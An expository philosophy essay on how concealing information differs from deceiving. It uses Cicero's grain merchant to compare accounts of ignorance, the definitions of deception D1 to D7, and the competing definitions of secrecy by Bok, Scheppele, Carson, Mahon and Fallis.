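# Concealing information and changing beliefs

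## Knowledge, belief and ignorance in another mind

Concealing information and deceiving can both leave another agent further from the truth. Someone who conceals tries to keep another person from finding something out, while someone who deceives gets another person to believe something false. The two often go together, since a person with something to hide may lie about it. But concealment affects what the other person knows and the evidence she has, while deception affects what she believes. The agent who holds the information is called the keeper, and the agent who goes without it or is misled is called the target.

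A standard example comes from the third book of Cicero's *De Officiis* (*On Duties*, translated by Walter Miller, 1913). During a famine at Rhodes, when food prices are very high, an honest merchant arrives from Alexandria with a large cargo of grain. On the voyage he saw other grain ships bound for Rhodes, which the Rhodians do not know about. He can tell them, or he can keep quiet and sell at the highest price he can get. Cicero presents the arguments of two Stoics who disagreed about the merchant's duty, and concludes that the merchant should tell them.

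Cicero's merchant chooses only between speaking and silence. The example becomes more useful with two further options: the merchant might take steps to stop the news from spreading, or he might tell the buyers that no ships are coming. (Cicero does go on to discuss false statements, but with a different story, about the sale of a villa.)

Suppose first that the merchant says nothing to a buyer who does not know that more ships are on the way. Suppose also that she does not expect him to mention any ships, since otherwise she might draw a conclusion from his silence. She still believes whatever she believed when she walked up to his stall. Months of famine may have convinced her that no help is coming, or she may never have thought about it.

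Now suppose that his sailors also saw the ships and would talk about them in the harbour, and that he keeps the crew on board until he has sold his grain. The buyer has the same beliefs and the same gap in her knowledge as when he stayed silent. The difference is that she would have learned about the ships from the sailors if he had let them ashore.

If he tells her that no ships are coming and she trusts him, she still does not know the truth, and he has also given her a false belief. If she does not trust him, the lie fails and may make her wonder why he raised the subject.

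A buyer who had already concluded that no ships were coming holds the same false belief in all three versions, so an observer can't determine what the merchant did from her final state of mind alone. The observer also has to consider what she would have believed or known if he had acted otherwise.

### Belief, evidence and knowledge

A proposition is the content of a statement, and it is either true or false. Here the proposition is that more grain ships are on their way to Rhodes. The buyer can believe it, or disbelieve it, which means believing that it is false. She can also consider it and neither believe nor disbelieve it, which philosophers call suspending judgement.

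These attitudes are all-or-nothing, but people are often more or less sure. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). A buyer who disbelieves in the ships might have a credence of 0.1, and the merchant's denial might lower it to 0.01. She disbelieves both before and after the denial, so describing her only in terms of belief and disbelief would miss the change. In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) develops his account for all-or-nothing belief, then extends it to credences.

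Belief does not correspond well to high credence. Kyle (2015), in *The New and Old Ignorance Puzzles*, gives the example of someone who sells his lottery ticket because he thinks it will probably lose. He may still not believe outright that it will lose.

Evidence is whatever a person has to go on in judging whether a proposition is true. For the buyer it might include a sail on the horizon, a sailor's gossip, the price of grain that morning, and the merchant's own word. Evidence can mislead, as the merchant's lie does. The keeper has no direct access to anyone's mind, so he influences beliefs mainly through evidence. He can leave the buyer's evidence as it is, block evidence that would have reached her, or add some of his own.

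Knowledge requires more than belief. The buyer cannot know that no ships are coming, however sure she is, because it is false. A true belief that is only a guess is not knowledge either. For a long time the natural suggestion was that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning true belief with good grounds. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and cases like them are now called Gettier cases. The philosopher Rik Peels describes one in *Ignorance is Lack of True Belief* (2011). He walks into his living room, sees that the clock shows 3 p.m. and believes that it is 3 p.m. He has good grounds, because the clock has always worked well, and his belief is true, because it is 3 p.m. But the clock stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. If he had come in ten minutes later, he would have read the same time and been wrong. Most philosophers agree that he does not know the time,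 because his belief is true only by luck.

The words "epistemic" and "doxastic" mark this difference. The first comes from the Greek for knowledge, the second from the Greek for opinion. In *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, Peels and Blaauw describe the traditional scope of epistemology as the theory of knowledge and of what knowledge requires, such as justification. The epistemic level of a person's mind therefore includes what she knows and the evidence she has, while the doxastic level includes what she believes and how strongly. Not every author keeps to this division (Fallis counts beliefs and credences among "epistemic states"), but without it the merchant's options are hard to tell apart. Confining his crew changes the evidence that reaches the buyer but may leave her beliefs unchanged. A successful lie changes both levels, since she cannot know about the ships while she believes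 that there are none.

### Kinds of ignorance

A person is in factive ignorance of a proposition when it is true and she does not know it. Every buyer from whom the merchant has kept the news is factively ignorant of it. But a person can fail to know something in several ways, and someone concealing information may care which one applies to his target.

Fallis takes up this point in an earlier chapter, *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* (2016), using a classification by Peels. He counts keeping someone ignorant as making them ignorant. One way to make someone ignorant is to cause a false belief. This produces *disbelieving ignorance*, in which the target misses the truth because she believes the opposite. Fallis's example is James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence. A member of Congress asked him whether the National Security Agency collected any type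 of data on millions of Americans, and he answered that it did not. At Rhodes, both the buyer who believes the merchant's lie and the buyer who had given up hope on her own are in this condition.

In *suspending ignorance*, the target has considered the question but not settled it. A buyer who has heard one rumour that a fleet left Alexandria and another that storms drove it back may reasonably reach no view. The merchant can keep her undecided by keeping her evidence balanced, without making her believe anything false.

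*Deep ignorance* goes further, because the target has never considered the question and so has no attitude to the proposition. This buyer is thinking about today's price and has not asked herself whether more ships might be at sea. According to the abstract titled *Introduction* (2016), creating deep ignorance does not mean making someone less confident in a proposition. The target has no confidence in it to lower. A lie can therefore backfire. If the merchant announces that no ships are coming, he ends the buyer's deep ignorance by raising the question, and she may go to the harbour and ask. If his customers have not thought of other ships, he does better to talk about something else.

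Peels's 2023 book on ignorance distinguishes six kinds, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first two are disbelieving and suspending ignorance. A third is that of someone who has begun to think about a matter but has not made up her mind, and a fourth is that of someone who has never considered it but would assent at once if she did. Peels now reserves "deep" ignorance for someone who has not considered a matter, could do so, and would need more evidence to form a belief. Someone who lacks the necessary concepts is in "complete" ignorance, like an infant at the market who has no idea what a ship is. The older, broader sense of "deep" is enough for the grain buyer, since the merchant's position is much the same whichever way she has neglected the question.

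### Lack of knowledge or lack of true belief

In each of these kinds of ignorance, the target does not believe the truth. A person can also believe the truth without knowing it, like the man with the stopped clock. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is ignorant.

Ignorance is usually defined as the lack of knowledge. Pierre Le Morvan, the chief defender of this account, calls it the Standard View, and both dictionaries and long philosophical usage support it. Peels defends a rival account, the New View, on which ignorance is the lack of true belief. According to Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020), the two views usually differ over justified true beliefs that fall short of knowledge and over false propositions.

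Peels relies mainly on how people use the word "ignorant". He finds it implausible to say that the man who looks at the stopped clock is ignorant that it is 3 p.m. The man has the time right, although he is ignorant of a different truth, that the clock has stopped. Peels thinks the same holds even for a belief with no good grounds. Jim, a truck driver in Miami, is convinced against all the evidence that he will be the next president, and so believes that the next president lives in Miami. The next president does happen to live there, but is a member of Congress Jim has never heard of. According to Peels, Jim is ignorant of a great deal, but not of the fact that the next president lives in Miami.

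Le Morvan replies that "ignorant" covers two conditions here. A person can be ignorant *of* a proposition, meaning they don't understand it, or ignorant *that* it is true. Jim plainly understands the proposition he believes, which may be why people are reluctant to call him ignorant. Kyle doubts this diagnosis because people can usually tell the two conditions apart once someone points them out, so Le Morvan needs to explain why they would confuse them in just these cases.

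Le Morvan's best argument is his own example of someone who trips in 1695, bangs his head, and because of the damage comes to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians did not prove until three centuries later. If ignorance is merely the lack of true belief, the blow ended his ignorance on the matter, which is very hard to accept. Le Morvan adds that on Peels's account a gullible person could reduce her total ignorance by believing everything she hears, since some of it will be true. Peels answers that he is analysing ignorance of a single proposition, not how ignorant a person is overall. This answer is weak, because it is difficult to see what a person's total ignorance could consist of other than the particular truths of which she is ignorant.

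Peels also argues from excuses. The director of a demolition company knocks down an old barn that is a historical monument. He has an excuse if he blamelessly believed that it was not a monument, but not if he correctly believed that it was one, even if his belief fell short of knowledge. Since people generally accept that blameless ignorance excuses at least in part, Peels concludes that the director with the true belief was not ignorant. Le Morvan objects that ignorance excuses only those acts to which it is relevant. But by "relevant" he means that it provides an excuse for the act, which makes his principle trivially true. He may still be right that the missing knowledge made no difference to what the director did, and this would explain why the director has no excuse without settling what ignorance is.

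One can agree with Peels about the clock and with Le Morvan about the blow to the head. The man with the clock had good grounds for his belief, while the man in 1695 had none. Several authors have looked for a position between or beyond the two accounts. In *Lucky Ignorance, Modality and Lack of Knowledge*, Piedrahita considers a tourist who looks at a real barn in a district full of barn façades. She does not know that it is a barn, because she could easily have been looking at a fake. Piedrahita argues that she is not ignorant of it either, because seeing the real barn put her in contact with the fact. He does not extend this to someone whose belief is true by sheer coincidence. In *Ignorance and Inquiry*, Duncan Pritchard finds both main accounts inadequate and ties ignorance to a failure of inquiry.

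Kyle describes a case that is a problem for both accounts of ignorance. A doctor thinks her patient very probably has strep throat and prescribes the antibiotic, but she waits for the test result before believing it outright. The patient does have it. The doctor neither knows this nor, strictly, believes it, yet it would be odd to call her ignorant of it. Her high credence seems to matter, but it plays no role in either account.

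Le Morvan allows that a man can be ignorant that a Canadian robbed him even if no Canadian did, since he cannot know what is false. Peels thinks that one can be ignorant only of truths. This disagreement doesn't affect the grain buyer, because the ships bound for Rhodes are real. But the dispute over whether someone with a true belief can still be ignorant does affect her if she has a lucky hunch that help is coming, because it bears on whether the merchant still has anything to keep from her.

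The merchant's options also make it unclear how concealing and deceiving are related. If he lies, he keeps the buyer from knowing about the ships, so deceiving looks like one way of concealing. But if he confines his crew to the ship, a buyer who wrongly believes that no help is coming keeps believing it because of him, so concealing looks like a way of deceiving. Is either a kind of the other, and can an agent do one without doing the other?

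## Deception as a change in what someone believes

Whether concealing information counts as deception depends on the definition of deception. James Edwin Mahon examines seven definitions, D1 to D7, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). The first four concern false beliefs. The last three are broader and also cover much of what the merchant at Rhodes does when he only hides the news.

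### Causing a false belief

According to the dictionary, to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives the people who see it, and so does an honest speaker whose listener misunderstands her. In Mahon's example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so she has accidentally given him a false belief.

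Adding the word "intentionally" rules out this case but not another. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, and he believes her. She has intentionally caused him to have a false belief, but she is only passing on her own mistake. D1 therefore defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

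Mahon lists several philosophers who think that people can deceive by accident or by mistake, which would make Steffi a deceiver. Others, such as Thomas Carson, say that she misled Paul, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without the intention. *A functional analysis of human deception* describes an argument by Alfred Mele, modelled on dictionary definitions, that deception can be unintentional. But the dictionary definition also covers the white object that looks red, so it is not a very good guide to deception between people.

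"Deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade". If a merchant lies to a buyer and she doesn't believe him, he has only tried to deceive her. A lie can also fail to deceive because it turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes to be false. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving them about where the comrade is.

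A person can also deceive without lying. Kant's example is someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Even a true statement can deceive if the hearer is suspicious enough. Pavel is going to Pinsk and says so, expecting the distrustful Trofim to conclude that he is really going to Minsk. If Trofim believes this, Pavel has deceived him.

The next objection to D1 concerns deceivers who have no opinion about whether what they say is true. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is. The bridge is in fact dangerous. D1 does not count this as deception because Michael never believed that the bridge was dangerous. D2, which Mahon takes from Carson, covers this case because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the proposition is true. It would also cover a merchant who knows nothing about other ships and assures his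 customers that there are none.

Mahon does not find this objection decisive. In an earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry, he suggests that Michael has merely misled Gertrude about the bridge, although he may have deceived her about his own beliefs. This is reasonable if Gertrude takes him to be giving his opinion, but it does not help with a second example, from Annette Barnes. Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one also lives, so that Evelyn will think she is seeing a real rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake and phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce can't tell which one Evelyn is looking at, so she does not believe that Evelyn is wrong. Still, her trick has worked, and Evelyn's mistake has nothing to do with Alyce's opinions, so D2 fits this example better.

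### Keeping a false belief alive

D1 and D2 both require the target to acquire a new false belief. A buyer who already believes that no more ships are coming doesn't acquire one, but the merchant can still stop her from finding out that she is wrong. D3 also counts it as deception to intentionally cause someone to persist in a false belief. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who published an influential classification of deception in 1977, proposed the test that the target would have lost the false belief without the deceiver's act. Mahon adds that a better chance of losing it may be enough.

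Mahon states D3 with the stricter condition from D1, that the deceiver knows or believes the proposition to be false. Cohen, in *Manipulation and Deception*, quotes Carson's definition with the weaker condition from D2. The weaker version is preferable because it handles both the bridge and the persisting belief.

Under D3, whether the merchant who confined his crew deceived a buyer seems to depend on his aim. If he kept his sailors on board so that she would go on thinking that no ships were coming, he deceived her. But he may not know what she thinks, and may only want to keep the news from getting out. In that case her continued mistake is a side effect of his plan, and it is doubtful whether he caused it intentionally.

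### The evidence condition

None of these definitions limits how the deceiver produces the belief. Suppose that Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by drugging him or operating on his brain. Andrew knows the belief is false and caused it on purpose, but it would be odd to say that he deceived Ben. If Andrew instead writes a book of supposed proof that vampires exist, and it convinces Ben, he has deceived him. D4 therefore adds an evidence condition, which requires the deceiver to bring about evidence and the target to have or keep the false belief on the basis of that evidence.

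One reason for the condition, according to Mahon (2007) in *A Definition of Deceiving*, is that deceiving someone must involve that person's own agency. Ben reads the book and draws a conclusion from it, whereas the drug bypasses his judgement. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, gives a reason that concerns the deceiver. An estate agent dresses like an expert, but the customer believes he is an expert only because a friend said so. The clothes made no difference to the customer's belief, so the agent has not deceived anyone.

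Mahon also says that Andrew does not deceive Ben if he merely gets him to read a vampire book that someone else wrote. This is harder to accept, because Mahon agrees that people can deceive with true statements. Suppose the merchant has an old letter from Alexandria which says that no fleet will sail, and he knows it is out of date. If he truthfully tells the buyer what the letter says, hoping she will believe it, he deceives her, and it is hard to see why handing her the letter without a word would be different.

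Philosophers also disagree about whether to define deception in terms of evidence. Cohen defines it in terms of communication, and describes people who intentionally cause false beliefs by manipulation without deceiving anyone. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply to Cohen, accepts that such cases exist and argues that they are more common than he suggests, but defines deception in terms of evidence. The evidence-based definition fits the packed bag more easily, since the thief draws his conclusion from something he sees, without being told anything.

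The evidence condition matters in the case of the merchant who keeps his crew on board, because he blocks evidence without adding any. The buyer infers from months of famine, for which he is not responsible, that no ships are coming. Under D3 he may have deceived her, but under D4 he has not. The exception is if she notices that a ship has arrived from Alexandria without news of others and takes this as a sign that there are none. The lack of news is then part of her evidence, and he brought it about.

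### Chisholm and Feehan's eight cases

D1 to D4 all define what Chisholm and Feehan call positive deception, in which the target gains or keeps a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan also recognise negative deception, in which the target loses a true belief or does not gain one. Mahon's examples are distracting a forgetful person so that he permanently forgets something, and hiding part of a newspaper so that someone won't read about a distant earthquake. D5 counts all four results as deception, as long as the deceiver causes them intentionally.

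Chisholm and Feehan then distinguish deception by commission, in which the deceiver causes the result, from deception by omission, in which he allows it. For example, someone who does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus allows the child to keep a false belief. D6 adds intentional omissions to D5. Each of the four results can be caused or allowed, which makes eight cases, and the grain merchant example can illustrate all of them.

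| Effect on the buyer | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: she gains a false belief | He tells her that no ships are coming, and she believes him. | Another trader tells her that no ships are coming. The merchant overhears and does not correct him. |
| Positive: she keeps a false belief | She already thinks that no ships are coming. He keeps his sailors on board so that she will go on thinking so. | She already thinks that no ships are coming. He does not tell her otherwise. |
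| Negative: she loses a true belief | A fisherman has told her about the ships. The merchant points out, truthfully, that the fisherman has been wrong before, and she no longer knows what to think. | A neighbour makes her doubt the fisherman's report. The merchant could confirm it but keeps quiet. |
| Negative: she does not gain a true belief | She has never thought about other ships. He keeps his sailors on board so that she will not hear of them. | She has never thought about other ships. He does not mention them. |

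Confining the crew and saying nothing to a buyer who has heard no report each appear twice in the table. The entries in each pair differ in what the buyer believed before she met the merchant. The merchant could do one kind of thing to one customer and the other kind to another at the same time, without knowing which was which.

The two negative cases in the bottom row are easy to confuse with the positive ones above them. Heidenreich describes a person prevented from acquiring a belief as continuing to believe that the proposition is not true. But that describes someone who keeps a false belief, which is a positive case, and a buyer in deep ignorance has no such belief.

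Sakama and Caminada (2010) later translated these forms of deception into formal logic in *The Many Faces of Deception*. Chisholm and Feehan's final definition, D7, is the same as D6 but without the requirement of intention. An argument in a blog post by the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) suggests that D7 counts far too many cases as deception. Suppose that the merchant honestly tells the buyer about the ships, and that she already wrongly believes he comes from Athens. She now believes that more ships are coming *and* that the merchant comes from Athens. This combined belief is false, and it is new, because she did not believe the first half before. The merchant has therefore caused her to acquire a false belief by telling her the truth. Pruss points out that the same happens most of the time when anyone tells anyone anything, since nearly everyone is confident of some falsehood. To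 avoid the conclusion that people constantly deceive each other, he says, one has to distinguish what a speaker intends from what he merely foresees, which is impossible under D7.

The later definitions also drop some conditions that the earlier ones added. D5, as Mahon states it, has no condition on evidence or on what the deceiver believes. If Andrew drugs Ben into believing in vampires, this again counts as deception under D5, and Steffi's honest mistake about Friday seems to count as well. Anyone who wants to include negative deception would do better to add it to D4.

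### Whether negative deception is deception

Mahon objects that D5 and the two definitions after it include negative deception, which may not be deception at all. The target neither gains nor keeps a false belief, so it is more accurate to say that someone has made or kept her ignorant. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, also distinguishes deception, which he defines roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, from preventing people from acquiring true beliefs.

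The main argument for this view is that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. A person who does not know the capital of Estonia is in a different position from one who thinks it is Riga rather than Tallinn. The difference also affects what people do, since a buyer who does not know whether ships are coming may go to the harbour and ask, while one who is sure that none are has no reason to.

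It may matter to people for its own sake, too. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, emphasise that people desire not to have false beliefs, and not just because of the consequences. A successful lie about the ships frustrates that desire, but keeping the buyer uninformed does not. She may well also want to know the truth, and keeping her uninformed would frustrate that desire.

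Mahon's second example is the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), in which a company called Lacuna erases its clients' memories of past relationships and of their visits to the clinic. This makes the clients ignorant, but Mahon says it does not deceive them. This is probably right, but the example is not a good test. The clients asked for the treatment, which is reason enough not to call them victims of deception. Erasing a memory also works directly on the brain, like Andrew's drug. Even if Lacuna implanted *false* memories, D4 would not count it as deception, because the clients would not have acquired them from evidence.

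There is also a historical argument, since Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas do not call hiding the truth deception. The admission carries some weight because it goes against their own classification. But it is evidence only about how two theologians used the word, and Chisholm and Feehan could answer that they are deliberately extending its meaning to group acts that have something important in common.

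In each of these acts, one person deliberately leaves another with fewer true beliefs than she would have had. The best example is the merchant who undermines the fisherman's report. The buyer had a very useful true belief, and the merchant gave her evidence in order to make her lose it. Assuming she draws no conclusions about what he knows, the case satisfies everything in D4 except the false belief. If he had successfully lied to her instead, she would have lost the same true belief and probably paid the same price for her grain.

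The difference looks even smaller when we treat belief as a matter of degree. Suppose the fisherman's report raised the buyer's credence in the ships to 0.9. The merchant's remark lowers it to 0.5, and a lie then lowers it to 0.1. Each step moves her credence 0.4 further from the truth, but only the second leaves her with a false belief. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of credences has little reason to say that deception begins between 0.5 and 0.1. The reply is that the second step settles a question that the first left open. This is a real difference, but it is one of degree, and there is no obvious credence at which a question becomes settled.

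A defender of negative deception has to accept that a person can be deceived about something without being wrong about anything. If the merchant deliberately does not mention what he paid for his ship, he intentionally allows the buyer to go on without a true belief, so by D6 he has deceived her. Almost everyone deliberately leaves out information in this way in almost every conversation. The defender can avoid counting all these omissions as deception by limiting negative deception to acts of commission, or to cases where the deceiver owes the target the information. Requiring that the information be owed would make deception partly a moral matter by definition, which none of D1 to D7 does.

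An opponent can accept that silence sometimes deceives, because whether the target's beliefs change is a separate question from whether the deceiver acts or stays silent. Mahon says in *Secrets vs. Lies* that withholding information with the intention that another person will believe something false is attempted deception. *The morality of deception* also allows that silence can deceive in some contexts, but finds a "large and principled break" between lying or misleading and merely not revealing something.

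The fisherman case is difficult for the opponent, who must say that the merchant did not deceive the buyer when he talked her out of a true belief, however carefully he planned it, but would have deceived her if she had gone on to conclude that there were no ships. This is uncomfortable but not absurd, since "deceive" is a success verb and success can depend on a small difference in the result. What D6 implies about ordinary silence is much harder to believe. So there is a good case for reserving "deception" for false beliefs, as long as nobody assumes that anything not called deception is harmless.

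The opponent also needs other words for what the merchant does in the negative cases, and usage is confusing. Mahon holds that keeping a secret is not deceptive, but in *Secrets vs. Lies* he calls concealment a form of deception. Someone who follows him would not say that the merchant conceals the ships from a buyer who has never thought about them, although in ordinary English the merchant does conceal them when he keeps his sailors on board.

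## Withholding, concealing and keeping secrets

Withholding information means having it and not giving it, while concealing it means acting, or staying silent, to keep someone else from getting it. A merchant who says nothing about the other ships withholds the news even if he just forgot to mention them, but he conceals it if he stays silent so that his customers go on paying famine prices. *A logical perspective on intending to keep a true secret* (2024), which expresses secrecy as a logical formula, draws a similar distinction between keeping a secret, which is always intentional, and omitting information, which may result from a mistake, ignorance, or assuming that the other person already knows.

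Philosophers have written far less about secrets than about lies. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon criticises three earlier definitions and proposes his own, which depends on the purpose of the conversation. Fallis objects that definitions in terms of concealing or withholding only describe possible means of keeping someone in the dark. He defines keeping someone in the dark by its effect on what that person believes.

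### Blocking and withholding information

The philosopher Sissela Bok (1983) defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching him, and so preventing him from learning it. This fits the merchant who keeps his sailors on board. Mahon objects that "prevent" is a success verb, and that a person can keep a secret without succeeding in anything. In his example, a man talking with a friend about a couple they both know does not mention that the couple are getting divorced, unaware that she has already heard. He has not prevented her from learning anything, so Bok's definition implies that he is not keeping a secret. But Mahon thinks that if she realises what he is doing, she can rightly accuse him of keeping one.

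Someone might defend Bok by saying that he is keeping a different secret, which is that he knows about the divorce. Mahon answers that her accusation would be just as fair if she had also known that he knew.

Kim Lane Scheppele (1988) defines a secret as a piece of information that one or more "social actors" intentionally withhold from others. Her definition does not require the withholding to succeed, so it leads to the same conclusion as Mahon's about the divorce. It also covers groups, such as a government agency that keeps a secret from a whole population. However, Scheppele holds that information is true by definition, which rules out false secrets. Mahon allows them. If someone believes that his friend Becks is having an affair and keeps this to himself, then according to Mahon he has kept a secret even if there was no affair.

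Mahon objects mainly that Scheppele's definition covers too much. A passenger on an aeroplane chats with the stranger in the next seat but does not tell her what he had for breakfast, that he has an inoperable tumour, or what he earns. He intentionally withholds all of this, but it would be odd to say that he is keeping three secrets from her. Strangers follow conventions about what they tell each other, and she does not expect to hear any of it.

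The passenger need not be keeping secrets even if the stranger wants to know these things. She may be very curious about his salary, and he may notice this, without his silence becoming secretive. People can also keep secrets from those who would rather not know. If a man does not want to hear that his wife is unfaithful, a friend who talks to him about her and never mentions the affair is still keeping a secret.

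In his 2010 book on lying, Carson defines "keeping someone in the dark". A person can keep another in the dark only if he knows something that she does not. He does so if he actively and intentionally prevents her from learning it. He also does so if he fails to tell her when he knows that she wants the information and could easily give it to her, or when he has a role in which people expect him to provide it. Carson says that he is not keeping his neighbour in the dark by failing to tell her that he used to be a Cub Scout.

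Mahon complains that the first part, like Bok's definition, does not explain why the neighbour is not in the dark. This seems unfair, because not mentioning the Cub Scouts hardly counts as actively preventing someone from learning about them. His objection to the clause about wanting to know is stronger, because that clause gives the wrong result for the curious stranger on the aeroplane, at least as a definition of secrecy. He also points out that Carson elsewhere says that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation or professional duty to provide it, and he concludes that the clause about roles really describes deception. But Carson says only that such withholding *can* be deception. A doctor who does not pass on a test result may leave the patient with no belief about the result, and the patient is then in the dark without being mistaken.

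### Mahon's scale

Mahon takes his own definition from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who described the maxims that people normally follow in conversation. Two of them concern quantity. A speaker should give as much information as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more.

Mahon uses these maxims to arrange seven kinds of act from the most to the least informative: candour, non-acknowledgement, informativeness, reticence, secrecy, deception and lying. An informative speaker tells the listener what the exchange requires, while a candid one volunteers more, like a customer who tells the bookshop assistant that one of the characters in the novel he is buying is really a friend of his. Kant thought that people who talk freely but prudently keep secrets better than quiet people do, because they can always bring up something else. Mahon replies that these talkers are not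 really being candid.

In non-acknowledgement, both people know something relevant, and each knows that the other knows it, but neither mentions it. In an example Mahon borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, an author meets a critic at a cocktail party soon after the critic has attacked his book in a review. They talk rather stiffly about real estate and their travels. This is not secrecy, because neither is keeping information from the other.

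Reticence and secrecy are more alike. According to Mahon, a keeper is reticent about a proposition when five conditions hold:

1. The keeper and the target are having an exchange.
2. The keeper believes the proposition.
3. The keeper believes that the target does not believe it.
4. The keeper believes that it is *not relevant* for the current purposes of the exchange.
5. The keeper does not assert it to the target.

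The definition of keeping a secret differs only in the fourth condition, where the keeper believes that the proposition *is* relevant. The second condition allows for false secrets, and the third allows the target to know already, as long as the keeper thinks she doesn't. The fourth explains why the passenger is only reticent with the stranger about his tumour, but may be keeping a secret if he does not tell his son.

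Mahon's definition depends heavily on what the keeper considers relevant. Suppose that the merchant sincerely thinks that only the price and quality of the grain are relevant to a sale. Then he is only reticent about the ships, even if every buyer in Rhodes would consider them relevant. Mahon accepts this result because he thinks that nobody can keep a secret without believing that he is keeping one. But whether someone considers information relevant is not a good test of whether he believes he is keeping it secret. A spy who chats with her neighbour about the weather does not think that her profession is relevant to the conversation. By Mahon's definition she is merely reticent about it, although she has spent years making sure that he does not find out.

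The five conditions also leave out the keeper's reason for silence, so they cover two cases that a definition of secrecy should exclude. A man who means to tell his wife about a phone call, but forgets when the doorbell rings, believes that the call is relevant and that she does not know about it. He satisfies the definition of keeping a secret. So does a merchant who takes the buyer up to a headland and lets her see the ships for herself, without asserting that they are coming.

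Deception comes at the end of the scale, but it can involve sharing more information than keeping a secret does. The merchant who truthfully reads out an old letter from Alexandria that he knows is out of date shares more than one who says nothing. The scale makes better sense as a list of increasingly serious ways of failing to be open, which is how Mahon later uses it when he discusses morality.

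The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that lying, on the traditional definition, requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission, though some authors count withholding information with the intent to deceive as lying. Silence can still be a statement if people have agreed on what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

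### Fallis's analysis

According to Fallis, you keep someone in the dark about a proposition if and only if you intentionally cause them not to have a true belief that it is so. You can do this by any means, including hiding evidence and keeping quiet. He thinks definitions based on concealing and withholding wrongly exclude clear cases of keeping someone in the dark.

Such definitions can miss cases like that of the merchant who talks the buyer out of believing the fisherman's report. She has already heard about the ships, so he can no longer block or withhold the information, but it is natural to say that he has put her back in the dark.

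Fallis can also explain why most silences are harmless omissions. Mahon reports that Fallis distinguishes between intending not to mention something and intending that the other person not know it. The passenger who doesn't mention his breakfast has only the first intention. If he avoids talking about his health to keep the stranger from knowing about the tumour, he has the second, and Fallis's analysis implies that he keeps her in the dark. Mahon would call this reticence too, since the tumour is still irrelevant to the conversation.

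### Four test cases

The table applies the five definitions to the passenger on the aeroplane, the friend who already knows about the divorce, the false secret about Becks, and a fourth case based on Fallis's mention of wanting to keep hackers in the dark about passwords. In the fourth case, a bank customer encrypts her password, and the hackers who want it never communicate with her. "Yes" means that, by that definition, the person is keeping a secret or keeping someone in the dark.

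| Definition | Stranger on the aeroplane | Friend who already knows | Secret that is false | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bok: blocking information | Yes, as Mahon reads her | No | Probably not, since nobody can learn what is false | Yes |
| Scheppele: intentionally withholding information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carson: preventing someone from learning, or failing to inform | Only if the passenger knows that she wants to know | No | No | Yes |
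| Mahon: not asserting something relevant | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply, as there is no exchange |
| Fallis: causing the lack of a true belief | Only if the passenger means her not to know | No | No | Yes |

Mahon and Fallis disagree about the friend and about the false secret, and both seem partly right in each case. It makes sense to say "I kept the divorce secret from her, but she had known for weeks", but it is a contradiction to say "I kept her in the dark about the divorce, but she had known for weeks". Someone can also swear to keep secret an affair that never took place, but he cannot keep anyone in the dark about it. The two cases suggest that keeping a secret and keeping someone in the dark are different concepts, although Fallis treats them as the same. Keeping a secret seems to depend on what the keeper believes and does, while being in the dark is a condition of the target.

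The hacker is a problem for Mahon's definition even as a definition of secrecy. Mahon says in a note that he discusses only exchanges and does not mean that people can keep secrets only during them. But he can't simply delete the first condition, because without an exchange there are no current purposes for the password to be relevant to. He would do better to replace relevance with an intention. On this version, someone keeps a secret if he believes something and acts or stays silent to prevent another person from coming to believe it. The bank customer, the spy and the friend who is silent about the divorce then all keep secrets, but the man who forgets the phone call does not. The passenger keeps no secret about his breakfast, though he keeps one about the tumour if he is deliberately hiding it from the stranger.

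### Whether deceivers keep secrets

Fallis and Mahon also disagree about how secrecy relates to deception. For Fallis, deceiving someone is one way to keep her in the dark. If the merchant convinces the buyer that no ships are coming, the buyer lacks the true belief that they are (unless she somehow believes both). James Clapper's answer to Congress, the example in *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?*, works the same way.

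Mahon holds that silence meant to cause a false belief is attempted deception and no longer keeping a secret. He imagines someone who spent the weekend at a concert in London and does not mention it to a colleague because he wants the colleague to think he was working on an important presentation. Mahon says that calling this keeping a secret under-describes it, and therefore misdescribes it.

This does not follow. Calling a murder a killing under-describes it, but the description is still true. Mahon's formal definition does not support him either, because the man who went to the concert meets all five conditions for keeping a secret, assuming he thinks his weekend is relevant. To exclude him, Mahon would have to add the condition that the keeper does not intend the target to believe anything false. Mahon has a reason to want this condition, since he goes on to compare the morality of keeping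 secrets with that of lying, and the comparison is simpler if no act is both. But that is a reason to separate pure cases of secrecy from mixed ones, not to deny that deceivers keep secrets.

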